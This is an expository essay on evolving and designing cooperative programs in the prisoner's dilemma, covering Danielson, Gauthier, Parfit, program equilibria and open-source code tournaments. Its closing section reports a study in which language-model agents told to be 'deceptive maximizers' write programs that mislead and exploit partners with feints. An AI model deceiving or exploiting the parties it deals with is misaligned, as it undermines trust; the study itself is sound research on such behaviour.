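One child is RC, and the other is the single line "return C", which is UC. Against the four simple rules (UC, "same", "opposite" and UD), each parent scores 8 in total, RC scores 9 and UC scores 4. Selection would keep RC and drop UC, producing reciprocal cooperation without anyone having thought of it.

Finding RC depended mostly on the experimenter's choice of tests. If the stock had contained only the test `reply(other, C)`, breeding could not have produced RC, because telling UC from "same" requires the second test. With both tests, there are only 16 ways to treat the four simple partners. If random programs were equally likely to fall into each of the 16, a starting population of 100 would have a 99.8% chance of containing an RC before any selection.

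The experimenter also has to decide how to score a match in which two evolved programs run each other forever. If it counts as mutual defection, two CCs score only 1 each. UD then does at least as well as CC against each of the four main agents, and better against UC, so selection would favour UD. Genetic programming makes the choice of agents less arbitrary, but the results still depend on the hand-written parts and scoring.

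### Philipps's crossings

Philipps proposed a simpler way to breed rules, using his levels of reflection. It starts with the two bare moves, C and D, and rewrites each at the first level as a pair of replies, one to a cooperator and one to a defector, so C becomes "C, C" and D becomes "D, D". Swapping the second replies of the two pairs gives "C, D", Gauthier's rule, and "D, C", the bully.

Crossing these two rules on the second level gives Danielson's rule, as an earlier section described. For each rule in the family, the table shows the replies to UC, "same", "opposite" and UD, in that order, and a reconstructed total score from playing those four rules in the prisoner's dilemma.

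| | One rule | Score | The other rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parents** | C, C, C, C (always cooperate) | 4 | D, D, D, D (always defect) | 8 |
| **First crossing** | C, C, D, D (Gauthier) | 8 | D, D, C, C (bully) | 4 |
| **Second crossing** | D, C, D, D (Danielson) | 9 | C, D, C, C | 3 |

The two scores in each row always add up to 12, because each reply earns its own points and crossing only redistributes the same replies between two rules. Any improvement in the population has to come from selection, which keeps the better of the two rules.

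Selection by score could easily have blocked Philipps's route, however, since the bully scores only 4 and might not survive to become a parent. Danielson's rule can be reached without the bully. Crossing constant defection with Gauthier's rule after the first reply also gives "D, C, D, D", along with "C, D, D, D", which scores 7. Constant defection and Gauthier's rule both score 8, so a computer that bred only from the best rules could still find reciprocal cooperation in two crossings.

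Philipps thought that the breeder should judge the rules by moral concepts from outside the simulation rather than leave the outcome to fitness, while making sure that the rules were robust enough for what he calls the "daily hassle". A breeder who objected to exploiting unconditional cooperators would discard Danielson's rule despite its 9 points and go on breeding from Gauthier's. This may be a sensible way to get decent rules, but it abandons Danielson's original aim of finding a non-moral reason to be moral, because moral judgement now decides which rules survive.

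Evolved rules are also matched against rules on their own level, and many of these matches have no determinate result. Philipps considered filling such gaps with a general moral principle such as Kant's categorical imperative, but he doubted that it would help. If the principle demands only consistency, it permits mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, though mutual defection is less pleasant. (Hegel made a similar objection to Kant.) Philipps instead had two players with the same rule cooperate whenever the rule itself did not determine their moves, a cruder default that he compares to professional solidarity. Danielson had suggested a similar but narrower default in *Artificial Morality*. Philipps's default gives two reciprocal cooperators 2 each, but it does the same for two bullies, which he accepts on the grounds that even crooks have some honour.

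### Preferences instead of programs

In his 2002 paper, Danielson turned from competition between cooperators and defectors to competition among cooperators. He took the question from economics, where David Levine had argued that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in bargaining experiments or in public goods games, where each player can pay into a pot that benefits everyone. People also seem to care how altruistic they think the other players are. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had then given a general account of reciprocal preferences that can survive evolution. They found that a wide variety can, but conjectured that fewer would survive if they had to compete with one another.

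Levine's formula shows how such preferences work. Each agent *i* has a level of altruism *aᵢ*, and the weight it gives to agent *j*'s payoff is

(*aᵢ* + *λaⱼ*) / (1 + *λ*)

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the other's altruism matters. With the standard payoffs, cooperating instead of defecting always costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2. An agent therefore cooperates if the weight is above one half. The table gives the weights for three levels of altruism, with *λ* set at one half for the sake of the example.

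| | Towards *a* = 0.8 | Towards *a* = 0.6 | Towards *a* = 0 | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* = 0.8** | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.53 | UC |
| ***a* = 0.6** | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 | CC |
| ***a* = 0** | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0 | UD |

Three of the four main agents reappear here, and none of them can get caught in a loop. The middle agent responds to its partner's altruism, which is a fixed number, rather than to a rule that may refer back to its own. No choice of numbers would produce the fourth agent, RC. The weight never falls as the partner becomes more altruistic, so an agent with this form of preference that cooperates with its own kind also cooperates with anyone more altruistic than itself, and cannot exploit the most generous partners.

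Danielson built some models in which agents had preferences about how altruistic others were, and some in which they ran working reciprocal strategies. He wrote them in JScheme, a version of Lisp that runs on the Java virtual machine. The CoMSES catalogue of computational models has no copy of the code, so anyone checking the results would have to rebuild the models from his description.

The reciprocal agents differed from one another, and Danielson had them compete in a variety of games. He reports three patterns that he had not built in:

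- a race to the "moral high ground"
- unstable cycles in which preferences kept changing
- hierarchies in which some cooperators exploited others, which appeared when the agents ran working strategies

A toy example shows how a race for the moral high ground could start. Suppose that every agent has a visible altruism rating and cooperates only with partners rated at least as high as itself. If everyone has a rating of 5, everyone cooperates and gets 2. A newcomer with a rating of 6 gets 3 from each encounter with a 5, because the 5s cooperate with it and it defects on them. The 6s take over, until a 7 displaces them in the same way. A newcomer with a rating of 4 would fail among the 5s, because it would cooperate with all of them and get nothing. Ratings can therefore only rise, and the average payoff drops during each takeover, falling from 2 to 1.75 when the newcomers make up half the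 population. All these agents are reciprocators of a sort, which makes it easier to see why Danielson found reciprocity necessary but not sufficient for the best level of cooperation.

Hierarchies are less surprising given how real programs test their partners. RC1 exploits UC, and an impostor can exploit RC1. Danielson concluded that if reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, the interaction that evolves around it will probably be complex, suboptimal and resistant to change.

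### What happens when altruism is hidden

In Levine's formula, the middle agent needs to know how altruistic its partner is. A selfish agent that could make its altruism look like 0.6 would get 3 from it. Alger and Weibull (2012) asked which preferences evolve when agents can't see each other's preferences. They found that a mixture of selfishness and morality is evolutionarily stable. The moral part values an act by what would happen if everyone did the same.

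Let *κ* be the weight on the moral part. In the standard dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 to such an agent, and defecting is worth 3(1 − *κ*) + *κ*, or 3 − 2*κ*. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2*κ* and defecting is worth 1. In both cases, the agent cooperates only if *κ* is above one half. Alger and Weibull show that the stable *κ* equals the degree of assortment, roughly how much more likely agents are to meet their own type than they would be under random matching. With random matching, the stable *κ* is zero, so evolution produces selfish agents, who all defect. The cooperators in Danielson's transparent games do not need assortment because they recognise one another.

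*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) comes closer to Danielson's first kind of model. Its agents are fully rational, but they act on their own valuation of the payoffs, while the real payoffs determine who reproduces. Altruism can evolve among them and promote cooperation, both when anyone can meet anyone and when the population has a structure. A hypothetical agent that values exploiting a cooperator at 1 instead of 3 shows how a distorted view of the payoffs could help. It wants to match its partner's move, so it defects against a partner it knows to be selfish and loses nothing. When it meets its own kind, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, although mutual defection is one too.

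People usually have to infer each other's motives from behaviour. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025) study the evolution of agents that do this across many games, instead of following a separate strategy for each. Such an agent can misjudge its partner in ways that a program with access to the partner's source code would avoid.

### Whether mixed populations last

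Danielson's work on evolving agents led him to think that reciprocators stabilise cooperation without eliminating either unconditional cooperators or free-riders. In his 1992 defence of RC, he had argued that a society of reciprocal cooperators would eliminate both.

Suppose the shares of the four main agents follow replicator dynamics, except that 1% of the offspring in each generation get a random design, each design on the list being equally likely. The shares settle at the levels below. The figures are a reconstruction, with shares given as rounded percentages, and the last column shows the average payoff per match.

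| Designs on the list | UC | UD | CC | RC | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC, UD | 0.5 | 99.5 | – | – | 1.01 |
| UC, UD, CC | 27 | 1.5 | 71 | – | 1.97 |
| UC, UD, RC | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 99 | 1.98 |
| All four | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 59 | 1.99 |

The results support the first half of Danielson's conclusion. Nearly everyone defects when there are no reciprocators, but when either kind of reciprocator is present, the population gets almost the full benefit of cooperation, even though new defectors keep arriving.

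Unconditional cooperators (UCs) do well alongside CCs but barely survive alongside RCs. Where CC is the only reciprocator, UCs make up more than a quarter of the population, because CCs cooperate with them as they do with each other and there are too few defectors to do them much harm. Where RCs are present, UCs make up only 0.4% of the population, and mutation alone supplies 0.25% in every generation. UCs average 1.97 in the population without RCs and 0.80 in the one with all four designs. The population as a whole averages 0.02 more with RCs.

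Free-riders (UDs) depend more on mutation than unconditional cooperators (UCs) do. If the mutation rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, UDs in the population with CCs fall from 1.5% to about 0.15%, while UCs stay at about 28%. If mutation stops, UDs die out, although they can persist if inspecting partners lowers an agent's payoff. Tolerance by reciprocators is therefore not enough to keep free-riders in the population; something must also reintroduce them or weaken the reciprocators.

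The test's four designs are hand-picked, which is one of the faults Danielson found in his early tournaments. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) used models and an experiment with people to examine what they call ambiguous reciprocity, a class of strategies that models of reciprocal altruism generally leave out. Once they included it, repeated interaction no longer supported cooperation reliably. Their result is about players who meet repeatedly, so it does not carry over directly to one-shot games between programs that read each other's code. But it shows that reciprocators had seemed to stabilise cooperation partly because modellers had left out certain rivals.

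## From choosing a disposition to designing an agent

Tournaments and simulations show how well different kinds of agent do. Gauthier wanted a stronger conclusion, that a rational agent will actually cooperate when the time comes. Between the scores and that conclusion lie three questions, and a match between two constrained maximizers shows how their answers can differ:

- *Which act is rational?* If the partner has already settled on cooperating, defecting brings 3 and cooperating brings 2. The usual theory of rational choice recommends defecting.
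- *Which disposition is it rational to adopt?* A constrained maximizer gets 2 from this partner and a straightforward maximizer gets 1, so an agent choosing between the two should become a constrained maximizer.
- *Which agent is it rational to build?* A designer who collects a program's winnings should pick the program that will earn most from the partners it is likely to meet. This might be CC, RC or something that no human being could be.

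Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have. Danielson's experiments mainly concern which agent to build.

### Dropping the disposition

A person who can choose a disposition can apparently change it later. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, reports an objection from Duncan MacIntosh along these lines. Suppose an agent does better as a constrained maximizer until its partner has committed to cooperating. After that, it does better as a straightforward maximizer, so a rational agent will switch back. Gauthier's own principle then recommends defecting, because the best disposition at the moment of action is the one that defects.

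Dean replies that if a policy is the best one for a situation, it would be perverse to call it wrong merely because that situation arises. This is a fair argument about consistency, but the agent can still gain a point by switching, and its partner knows this.

Transparency protects against an agent that plans to switch, since the partner would see the plan. It is less clear that it protects against an agent that sincerely intends to cooperate and later changes its mind. To rely on such an agent, the partner would have to see that the intention will last.

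If a program will start defecting once its partner has committed, the instruction to do so is already in its text, and a partner that analyses the text correctly will predict defection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a designer's conditional strategy defines a kind of player instead of expressing an intention.

J. V. Howard had a related reason for replacing people with programs. Anatol Rapoport had argued in 1966 that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate. This argument seems to give a player control over someone else's choice. Howard compares it to A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. Howard wanted to avoid the "murky waters" of free will and backwards causation, so he built a model that did not assume its players were rational. Two copies of his program MIRROR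 make the same move because they run the same instructions.

The designer of a fixed program can still reconsider. If Row's designer could replace CC with UD after Column's program had read CC, Row would get 3 instead of 2. The designer must therefore be unable to change the program between the inspection and the move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a hypothetical arrangement that meets this requirement. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use, and both submit their programs to one computer, which runs them together. Each program can read the other, and neither programmer has a chance to replace their own.

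### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Derek Parfit argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. His objection does not depend on anyone changing their mind.

In his main example, two transparent people are alone on a desert island. One has a bomb and hopes to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set it off. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, because the bomber will then see that threats are useless. This works until the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a rational disposition, then refusing was rational, even though handing over a coconut would have saved both their lives.

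Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, then revised his principle to exclude dispositions that had turned out to make the agent's life go worse. Parfit answers by changing the story so that ignoring threats once saved the person's life, which makes the disposition beneficial on the whole, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Handing over the coconut would now lead to freedom, but under the revised principle the person should still refuse.

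Gauthier could avoid this result by requiring that the disposition be beneficial at the time of acting. But the disposition to keep a promise often fails this requirement too. Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but if they could later break the agreement secretly, they would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to do so. Gauthier thus has trouble finding a principle that justifies keeping such promises without also justifying dying for a coconut.

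Turning the agent into a program does not avoid Parfit's objection, because he considers the case in which the threat-ignorer cannot overcome his disposition. He thinks this inability might excuse the refusal from some kinds of criticism without making it rational. By the same reasoning, Parfit could accept every score in Danielson's tournaments and still deny that CC's cooperation with its copy is rational. It may be rational to build CC, and CC may be unable to defect against its copy, but once the copy's move is settled, cooperating brings 2 and defecting would have brought 3.

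The programs differ from another of Parfit's examples, which he takes from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The madness protects his family, but the burning does no good. Parfit sees the acts that follow from a useful disposition as side effects like this, and thinks the disposition could in principle work without them.

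CC's cooperation is harder to separate from its benefits. Its partner cooperates because it correctly predicts that CC will cooperate, and that prediction can be correct only if CC does cooperate. A designer who wants the partner's cooperation therefore has a good reason to build a program that cooperates. But this does not make the act of cooperating rational by Parfit's standard, under which only the act's own effects count.

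According to the publisher's summary of *Artificial Morality*, Danielson's central thesis is that his moral agents are more successful in crucial tests, "and therefore rational". Parfit's argument challenges this inference from success to rationality. If "rational" just means "successful as a design", the thesis follows from the scores, but then it answers a designer's question, not the question of someone who has made a promise and wonders whether to keep it.

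Elder makes a similar complaint in the form of a dilemma. If software robots differ from people in important ways, Danielson must explain why their scores matter to what people owe one another. If they do not, Elder thinks Danielson has a poor conception of people. Danielson's programs lack people's ability to reconsider, which is an important difference and part of the reason his experiments work.

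### One rational chooser or two

Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to an early version of Gauthier's argument. Gauthier began with the standard theory, on which rational acts are the ones that benefit the agent most, and argued that this theory recommends adopting his own. Because the two theories are incompatible, Gauthier's is false if the standard one is true. And if the standard theory is false, its recommendation is no reason to accept Gauthier's.

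Dean thinks that straightforward and constrained maximization are compatible in the cases that matter. He relies on Gauthier's distinction between parametric choices, in which everything except the agent's own behaviour is fixed, and strategic choices, in which other people's choices may depend on the agent's. The two theories give the same advice about parametric choices. An agent could therefore use straightforward maximization to choose a disposition, if that choice is parametric, and use constrained maximization in its dealings with others.

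Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, disputes that the choice is parametric. He argues that Gauthier's case works for a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, but that when two rational actors confront each other, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

A small example, which is not Franssen's, shows the difficulty. Suppose that two constrained maximizers recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximizer also mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one of its own kind 20% of the time, and then cooperates and gets 0. The average payoffs, with Row's first, are:

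| | Column is constrained | Column is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is constrained** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| **Row is straightforward** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Row should become a constrained maximizer if the chance that Column is also constrained exceeds one third. For a newcomer to a population of rule-followers, that chance is the share of them who are constrained. If half are, the newcomer averages 1.3 as a constrained maximizer and 1.2 as a straightforward one. But if Column is also a rational chooser, Column's decision depends on what Row is likely to choose, which is what Row is trying to decide. If both become constrained, or both become straightforward, neither regrets the choice.

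Programs that read each other perfectly don't risk a mistake, so a designer choosing between CC and UD loses nothing by submitting CC, as in Gauthier's original calculation. If the designer can also choose UC or RC, the decision is still easy, because RC does at least as well as the other three against each of the four programs.

The difficulty returns when the list also includes X, a program that refuses to cooperate with reciprocal cooperators. Against X, RC gets only 1, while CC gets 2. The choice between RC and CC now depends on whether the other designer is more likely to submit UC or X, and the other designer may be asking a similar question. Using fixed, readable programs therefore resolves Franssen's objection for a short list of designs, but not in general.

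### Choosing how to choose

Late in his book, in a passage quoted in *Rational Choice for Machines*, Danielson writes that what best advances a player's interests is "the manner in which he chooses" his principles, rather than the principles themselves or his particular acts (p. 189). The book has a chapter on flexible players, and Danielson promotes communicating, testing and copying principles.

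The sketch below is a simple player of this kind, though not one of Danielson's:

```
flexible(other):
    for each of UC, UD, CC and RC
        work out what a player with that rule would get from other
    adopt the rule with the highest payoff
```

Against UC, this player adopts UD or RC and gets 3. Against X, it adopts CC and gets 2, whereas a player that always used RC would get 1. Its total over one match each against UC, UD, CC, RC and X is 10, while CC and RC each total 9. A designer who does not know which partners to expect therefore has a good reason to build a player that tests several principles before settling on one.

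These scores assume that the partner looks only at the rule the flexible player has adopted. If X instead examined how the player chooses rules, it would find that the player exploits UC and would refuse to cooperate. The flexible player would then get 1 from that match and 9 in total. Two flexible players would also have a problem when matched with each other, since each needs to know the other's rule before adopting its own.

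The method of choosing principles is therefore one more rule that a partner can read and respond to. Danielson's claim is good advice about what to build, but it doesn't answer Parfit, because a player with an excellent method for choosing principles may still choose one that requires it to give up a point.

### The designers as players

Franssen's problem becomes more precise if the players are designers who each submit a program and receive its payoff. Tennenholtz calls the stable outcomes of such a game program equilibria, and regards them as a rigorous way to implement the conditional moves that Danielson and others had discussed. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) suggests that the same kind of game could model people who design AI agents to act for them.

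Let Σ be the set of programs that the designers may submit. Let run(*p*, *q*) be the move that program *p* makes when it reads program *q*, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the payoff for making move *a* against move *b*. A designer who submits *p* against *q* gets

*U*(*p*, *q*) = *u*(run(*p*, *q*), run(*q*, *p*)).

The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if neither designer could do better by submitting something else while the other program stays the same:

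- *U*(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*(*p*′, *q*) for every program *p*′ in Σ
- *U*(*q*, *p*) ≥ *U*(*q*′, *p*) for every program *q*′ in Σ

This is the ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs instead of moves. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops so that every match has an outcome. CC and RC need a different safeguard, so the checks below count an unfinished match as mutual defection and assume that both agents predict their partners correctly.

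When both designers submit CC, each gets 2. Suppose one of them switches to another program. CC cooperates only if that program will cooperate in return, in which case the designer who switched still gets 2. If CC defects, that designer gets at most 1. Neither designer can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to RC against RC. RC's extra test makes it defect on some partners that CC would cooperate with, but RC never cooperates with a program that defects on it, so a designer facing RC cannot get a payoff above 2.

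If both designers choose UD, each gets 1. UD always defects, so a designer who switches to another program gets 1 if that program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither designer gains by switching, so this pair is also an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of moves is an equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always make those moves are a program equilibrium.

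CC against RC also qualifies, because each gets 2 and neither can be exploited. The other six pairings of the four main agents don't qualify. When UC meets UC, for example, either designer could switch to UD and get 3. When UD meets CC, UD's designer could switch to CC and get 2 instead of 1.

Making programs readable adds cooperative equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If each designer expects the other to submit the unconditional defector (UD), neither gains by submitting anything else.

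### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium. His result resembles the "folk theorems" for repeated games, in which players can sustain many outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who departs from the agreed one. In his game, the programs carry out the threat within a single round.

Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can produce them by choosing moves with some probability, independently of one another. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to with their harshest punishment. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 1, because the harshest punishment is to defect, and the punished player can always defect in return.

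The proof relies on comparing texts, as MIRROR does. All the designers submit the same text, which gives each player's part in the agreed outcome and the punishment for each player who submits something else. For example, two designers could agree on this program:

```
if the other program's text is the same as mine
    if I am playing as Row
        return C
    if I am playing as Column
        return C with probability 0.6, otherwise D
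otherwise
    return D
```

Row averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and Column averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Column gets twice as much, but Row's designer cannot gain by submitting another program, because Column's program would then defect and leave Row with at most 1. The arrangement is stable as long as Column cooperates at least half the time. Below that, Row would average less than 1, and its designer would do better with UD.

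Players who randomise independently cannot carry out some arrangements that designers might want. If the temptation T were 5, two players could toss a coin to decide which of them defects and average 2.5 each. If they randomise separately with the same probability, they can average at most 2.125, because they sometimes both defect or both cooperate. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, credits Kalai and colleagues with a more general theorem that covers coordinated play. Fortnow's own model accounts for programs' computing time, which Tennenholtz's leaves out.

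The folk theorem is encouraging because it means cooperation can be stable in a single meeting, but it also makes equilibrium a weak test of a design. Mutual defection, full cooperation and a wide range of unequal bargains are all equilibrium outcomes, so a designer who knows only that a program belongs to some equilibrium has little basis for deciding whether to submit it.

### Winning a tournament and being in equilibrium

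To test for a program equilibrium, we hold one opponent fixed and consider every program that might replace our own. A tournament has a limited list of entrants and scores each by its total against all of them, so a program can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

CC1 and RC1, the simple working versions of CC and RC from an earlier section, are an example. The table gives their totals in a tournament with UC, UD and MIRROR, including each program's match against a copy of itself, and shows whether two copies of each program form an equilibrium. The figures are a reconstruction.

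| Program | Tournament total | Equilibrium with its own copy? |
|---|---|---|
| UC | 4 | no |
| UD | 7 | yes |
| CC1 | 8 | yes |
| MIRROR | 8 | yes |
| RC1 | 9 | no |

RC1 wins the tournament, but two copies of it are not in equilibrium. A designer who knew that the other would submit RC1 could submit the impostor that cooperates only with UC and score 3, rather than the 2 from mutual cooperation. The tournament did not include this impostor, so RC1's total does not reflect this weakness.

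If the impostor joins the tournament, it ties with CC1, MIRROR and RC1 at 9 points. It gets 3 points against RC1 but only 1 each against UD, CC1, MIRROR and its own copy. So a program that is ideal against one opponent may only tie for first place against a mix of opponents.

UD has the opposite record to RC1. It is in equilibrium with its copy but finishes behind three other programs because it never cooperates with agents that would have cooperated in return. These lost opportunities don't affect whether it is in equilibrium, which depends only on what happens against one particular opponent.

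For the same reason, program equilibrium cannot settle Danielson's disagreement with Gauthier. CC and RC differ only in how they treat partners such as UC, and UC is in none of the equilibria among the four main agents. A tournament can show the difference, but which of the two scores higher, and by how much, depends on which other agents enter.

J. V. Howard's ideal was a whole population running MIRROR, which a few invaders could not exploit. This is close to an equilibrium standard and shares its practical drawback that the designers must somehow arrive at the same text. Two designers who have agreed on a program can rely on its being an equilibrium, but without agreement they may submit programs from different equilibria. If one submits MIRROR and the other submits the program with the unequal bargain, the texts don't match and both get 1.

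## Later tournaments and programs written by language models

Open-entry tournaments show how programs perform when their designers have not agreed on a design. The first large one took place in 2013, and the winning programs did not read their opponents' code.

### The 2013 LessWrong tournament

Alex Mennen ran the tournament on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries. Each was a function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, that took the other program's source code as its input. Every pair played a single round with the payoffs used here, and no program played against its own copy. If a program returned no move within ten seconds, it was scored as if it had cooperated and its partner was scored as if the program had defected, so nobody could gain by making a partner crash.

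The top three programs all moved at random. Margaret Sy's winning entry defected about 80% of the time and scored 39 points. The two runners-up tossed a fair coin. If every program had cooperated, each would have scored 40.

Much of this was luck. Three entries were the same unconditional cooperator (UC), yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader later reran the whole tournament 100 times, and the order changed:

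| Entry | How it played | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated only with UCs | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | defected in practice | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | random, mostly defecting | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | copied or exploited its partner | 34 | 34.4 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | tossed a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | tossed a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| nshepperd | meant to act like CC | 25 | 26.6 |
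| HonoreDB | meant to act like RC | 23 | 26.4 |
| three UCs | always cooperated | 24–28 | 26.1 |

Quinn's program, which came first in the reruns, is almost the reverse of RC. It cooperated only with UCs, the one kind of partner that RC exploits. An earlier section described a hypothetical impostor like this, which fools any program that judges its partners by how they treat a UC. Some entrants had written such programs, and the rules gave one as an example. Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a partner that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1.

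The runner-up in the reruns was a variant of "MimicBot", a design that entrants had discussed before the deadline. MimicBot usually copies the move its partner makes in a simulation, like the ε-grounded FairBot that Oesterheld published six years later. Selbram had added a test to detect partners that did not simulate their opponents properly. Hardly any partners passed, so the program acted like an unconditional defector (UD).

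Danielson ranks both RC and CC above UD, and at least two entrants tried to write similar programs. HonoreDB's program, which was close to RC, ran its partner twice against a disguised UD, defected if the partner cooperated both times, and otherwise acted as a MimicBot. But HonoreDB had hurriedly cut it down because of bugs, and it ran out of time against Quinn's program.

The other attempt, by nshepperd, originally included both of RC's tests. Its author then removed the second, fearing that other programs would refuse to cooperate with anything that exploited a UC, the same danger that program X posed to RC in an earlier section. This made the program a version of CC, and the author regretted the change after learning that three people had submitted UCs. The program also crashed whenever it simulated a partner that used Scheme's command for running other code, so its score is weak evidence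 of how well CC performs.

Mennen did not report how many entries looped or crashed. The entrants' accounts mention this one crash and HonoreDB's time-out, and BloodyShrimp thought there had been few other programming errors. The four longest programs ran a timer alongside their simulations so that they could stop simulating a slow partner, so loops were a smaller problem than one might expect from the theory.

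The population was a bigger one. RC's lead over UD in the four-agent model equals the combined share of CCs and RCs, and this tournament had few working programs of either kind. It also had four entries that moved at random, which are difficult for a program that tests its partners by running them. A coin-tosser may cooperate in the test and defect in the match. It passes CC's test half the time and both of RC's tests a quarter of the time. The average payoffs, which are a reconstruction, are:

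| Program | Its average against a coin-tosser | The coin-tosser's average |
|---|---|---|
| UC | 1 | 2.5 |
| UD | 2 | 0.5 |
| CC | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| RC | 1.75 | 1 |

UD does best here because it never treats a move that happens to be cooperative by chance as evidence that the other agent is disposed to cooperate. None of Danielson's four main agents moves at random, so this problem does not arise among them.

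### Repeated matches

LessWrong users held another tournament in 2014, with eleven programs and matches of 100 rounds. The programs could run one another but not read one another's code. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs tied for first place. All three used simulation to find out whether their partner would punish defection, cooperated if it would, and usually defected if it would not. A program that always defected never survived the first stage.

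*Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes a larger tournament with a similar result, held on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Entrants wrote JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters, which could read their partner's code, run it, and see the history of their match. Each program played a match of 1 to 100 games against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs. Its score for each match was its average payoff per game.

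Of the 62 submissions, 42 lasted to the end. The organiser rejected seven beforehand for interfering with variables outside their own code, and an eighth because its author never sent it. Twelve more failed during play, eight because of syntax errors, three because they returned something that was not a move, and one because it simulated a rival apparently built to shut down any program that ran it.

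The winning program, by a user called Multicore, scored 85.5 points, slightly more than the 84 each program would have scored if all had always cooperated. It simulated its partner to predict the partner's next move, and then to predict how the partner would respond if the winner defected twice in a row. If the partner would cooperate now and defect after each defection, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected, except against a copy of itself. These two checks are essentially RC's tests, adapted to a repeated game. To avoid a loop, the winner gave the simulated partner the text of tit for tat as input instead of the winner's own text.

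The next table compares the average payoff per game in the four-agent line-up from an earlier section with the results of the two tournaments. Multicore's program stands in for RC, tit for tat stands in for CC, and selbram's entry stands in for UD in 2013.

| | Four-agent line-up | 2013 reruns | 240-character tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RC** | 2.00 | – | 2.03 |
| **CC** | 1.75 | – | 1.58 |
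| **UD** | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.36 |
| **UC** | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.01 |

The 240-character tournament reproduces Danielson's order, and the figures for RC and UC are surprisingly close to those of the tiny line-up. The result supports RC's way of sorting partners, but not Danielson's thesis that constraint is advantageous. As with tit for tat, a straightforward maximizer would also cooperate with partners that could retaliate later, so by Danielson's test the winner was not a moral agent.

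The betting also gave some designers a reason to submit programs that would lose. One entrant, roma, submitted three programs that favoured Multicore's program, explaining that a good way to profit was to pick a strong program, help it win and bet on it. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without such help. Still, a designer whose reward differs from the program's score is playing a different game from the one in Danielson's experiments.

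### Programs written by a language model

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, replaced the human entrants with a language model. They first tested whether such models could understand a strategy from its code. Twelve models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each program would cooperate with a UC for ten consecutive rounds. (CC and RC also differ in whether they cooperate with a UC.) The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and class names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that used chance, which had also troubled the 2013 entrants.

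Only one model, the open-weight Kimi K2, wrote programs for the games. Two agents based on it each wrote a Python program. The programs played ten rounds, and each could read the other's code. The agents then saw the results and each other's programs, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times per run, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

The agents had one of three aims:

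- *Payoff maximizers* tried only to get a high score.
- *Cooperative maximizers* also sought a high score, but without deceiving or exploiting their partner.
- *Deceptive maximizers* could mislead their partner wherever it helped.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The cooperative agents rarely wrote programs to exploit a weakness in the partner's last program, and mostly wrote defences against its tricks. The deceptive agents tried exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints often. The plain payoff maximizers wrote some exploits and some defences. Every type tended to score best against cooperative agents, so the cooperative agents lost something by their restraint, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their partners.

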